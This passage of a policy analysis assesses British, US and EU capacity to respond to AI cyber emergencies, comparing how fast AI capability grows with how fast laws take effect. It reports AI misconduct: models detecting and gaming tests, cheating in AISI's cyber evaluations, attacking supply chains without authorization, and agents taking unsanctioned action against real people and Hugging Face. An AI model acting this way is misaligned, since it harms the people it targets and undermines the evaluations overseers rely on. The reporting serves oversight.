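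Britain has moved in the opposite direction. AISI received £240 million in the 2025 Spending Review, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts its annual budget at about £66 million. Estimates of its funding range from almost six times CAISI's (Transformer) to about eight times (Associated Press). The money seems to have produced useful work. Transformer notes that OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately.

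The EU AI Office has grown from nothing but remains small for its task. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people, and EU pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for them, according to the Swedish article *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS). If all 38 people the office was recruiting to monitor AI companies joined the evaluation unit, it would have 74 staff, about half the number the Swedish article suggests.

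### What auditors and scientists have found

Public auditors have examined government cybersecurity more than AI emergencies. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had made 1,610 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010, and 567 were still open in May 2024. In December 2024, GAO reviewed agencies' assessments of AI risks in critical infrastructure and found that none had measured both how much harm an event could do and how likely it was. It recommended that the Department of Homeland Security improve its guidance, and the department agreed.

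In August 2026, five House Democrats asked GAO to review how the staff cuts had affected CISA's work. They wrote that little is known about the effects. The public evidence is indeed limited, but that doesn't indicate what auditors would find.

Britain's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that one in three government cybersecurity posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff in 2023–24. It also concluded that the government would miss its 2025 target of making critical functions much harder to attack. The staffing gap matters for AI incidents because a ministry under attack needs its own staff to find the intruder, in addition to AISI's experts, who can explain what a model does.

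DSIT lists a similar weakness among its principal risks, warning that "an absence of tested plans" could delay its response to a major incident. The entry doesn't prove that the plans are missing, but DSIT carried the risk over from the previous year and still listed it in March 2026.

The European Court of Auditors found in 2022 that the EU institutions' cyber preparedness did not match the threats they faced. The EU responded with a regulation, in force since January 2024, that gave its institutions common security duties and a stronger CERT-EU. CERT-EU identified the AI tool behind the October 2026 attack on the Commission, a sign that analysis has improved, although the attackers still disrupted the Commission's work.

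The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, finds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is a weaker guide to what they will do later. This is a problem for any government that measures progress by the number of models it tests. In July, AISI reported finding cheating by models in all of its cyber evaluations. More tests are therefore useful only if the testers can also tell when a model is gaming them.

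### The pace of AI and the pace of law

In April 2026, Jarvis told a conference in Glasgow that "we cannot fight a machine speed threat with human speed bureaucracy", Futurescot reported. AISI's research suggests how fast the threat may be growing. It estimates a model's time horizon, the length of cyber task, measured by how long it would take a human expert, that the model can complete on its own with a given reliability.

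In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024 (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends by a wide margin. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

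Models have also improved at longer attacks. In March 2026, AISI reported tests of seven models in simulated networks, where an attack requires many steps in sequence. That spring, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step attacks. In September, AISI found that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software supply chains without authorization more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

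To compare this pace with that of legislation, we can calculate how much the time horizon would grow between a law's adoption and the date it applies:

growth = 2^(months of delay ÷ doubling time in months).

| Law | Adopted or signed | Applies from | Delay in months | Growth if doubling takes 8 months | Growth if doubling takes 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's amended Cybersecurity Law | October 2025 | January 2026 | 2 | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
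| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 12 | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| EU AI Act, enforcement against general-purpose models | June 2024 | August 2026 | 26 | 9.5 times | 46 times |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | June 2024 | December 2027 | 42 | 38 times | 490 times |

The largest figures are illustrations, because nobody knows whether the trend will last that long and because the AI Act's delay began before the period AISI used for its faster estimate. The delay between passing a law and its taking effect still clearly matters, since the models being regulated changed little during California's delay but substantially during the EU's. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU then lengthened the delay for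 high-risk systems.

Plans can fall behind too. In October 2026, CISA published a new strategy that promises faster responses and exercises to assess readiness. The agency has 180 days to say how it will carry out the strategy and measure success, and a year to report on progress, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* (2026). At AISI's faster rate, the time horizon would more than double in those 180 days.

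Governments also have less time before an ability spreads beyond a developer's control. AISI found that two downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that plans to stop a dangerous model by calling its developer may therefore have only a few months before anyone can download a similar one.

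### Why the comparison is only suggestive

The danger a model poses does not grow in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do. AISI's simulated networks contain vulnerabilities for the model to find, whereas a real attacker may face defenders who notice and respond. The measurement also depends on the test's rules. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the 4.7-month estimate assumes an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text. AISI has since found that raising such limits changes both what models can do and how fast they appear to improve.

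Serious attacks in Britain have increased more slowly than a time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months, which would grow almost sixfold in a year. The security minister told the CYBERUK 2026 conference that the National Cyber Security Centre had handled over 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, more than double the year before. Time horizons and incident counts measure different things, and AI may not have caused the increase in attacks, but the difference in growth is a reason not to read a test result as a forecast of damage.

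Defenders use AI as well. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Without AI, those flaws might have stayed hidden until an attacker found them. But the defenders had to accept immediate disruption, and organisations that heard late or could not patch quickly were more exposed than before.

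Governments can also act without a new law, as the Commerce Department did when it suspended Anthropic's models in June. The delay between a law's adoption and its application is therefore a poor measure of how fast officials can respond to one dangerous model, though it is a better measure of how long companies can go without having to report incidents or allow inspections.

### Which claims hold up

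The grades below cover only what outsiders can check. "Untestable" means the claim could be true, but the public evidence cannot show whether it is.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Britain has greatly expanded its ability to test AI | Supported | Staff and funding have grown, and developers publish vulnerabilities that AISI found |
| AISI leads the world | Untestable | It is far larger than CAISI, but secret and Chinese programmes are hard to compare |
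| Britain's spending will keep it a step ahead of hostile users of AI | Untestable | The money is new, and no published measure compares attackers with defenders |
| Companies' safeguards are improving | Supported | AISI's tests found progress, though it could still bypass every system |
| The US is rebuilding CISA | Supported | Hiring has resumed, but the agency remains far below its earlier size |
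| Cuts at CISA refocused it on its core duties | Contradicted | Its own acting director reported 40% vacancies in key mission areas |
| Reorganising the White House teams will integrate cyber programmes effectively | Untestable | The White House announced the plan in late November without a completion date |
| The EU can now enforce its rules on the most powerful models | Supported | The AI Office has legal powers and has begun asking for information, with few staff |
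| The AI Act is a strong basis for dealing with rogue agents | Untestable | It is still unclear whether the Act covers a company's internal tests |
| China is building an effective system for AI emergencies | Untestable | Its plans and laws are public, but there is little public evidence of how they perform |

Most of the supported claims are about growth in a government's resources or powers. Claims about staying ahead of attackers or responding effectively are harder to check because governments rarely publish the response times needed to test them. A contradicted claim about CISA doesn't mean that its current recruitment will fail.

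### New institutions and their first tests

Optimists can fairly reply that these institutions started from almost nothing. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, and the EU AI Office followed in 2024. Within three years, government scientists were finding weaknesses in unreleased models and publishing estimates of how quickly AI was improving. AISI has also been unusually open about its own failure. After its agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test, it published an incident report, described the security changes it had made or planned, and investigated why the model behaved that way.

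That record is good evidence that a new institution can learn. But rapid growth is easier from a low starting point, and the starting point doesn't change how much capacity a crisis would require. The AI Office could double the number of people who supervise the most powerful models and still have too few.

Sceptics reply that nobody has seen the new bodies handle a serious crisis between states. The June suspension came closest to a test for CAISI, and the result was discouraging. The centre seems to have evaluated the model days before the order, but Transformer reports that the centre's findings had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers and business leaders fought over. The United States had the technical expertise it needed, but the officials with the power to decide did not have to use it.

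The EU faced an early test when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than a month before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had responded with "silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The criticism was slightly unfair, since the office could not yet open a formal investigation or impose fines. Its requests for information in August were more encouraging.

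The sceptics' argument also has limits, because most emergency bodies are untested when they are new, and a government cannot stage a real confrontation to check that they work. But it can run unannounced exercises in which the testing institute has to brief ministers and the foreign ministry has to warn another country. Britain's new unit for rogue agents would be a good place to start, because its staff could practise handing over to diplomats before habits form.
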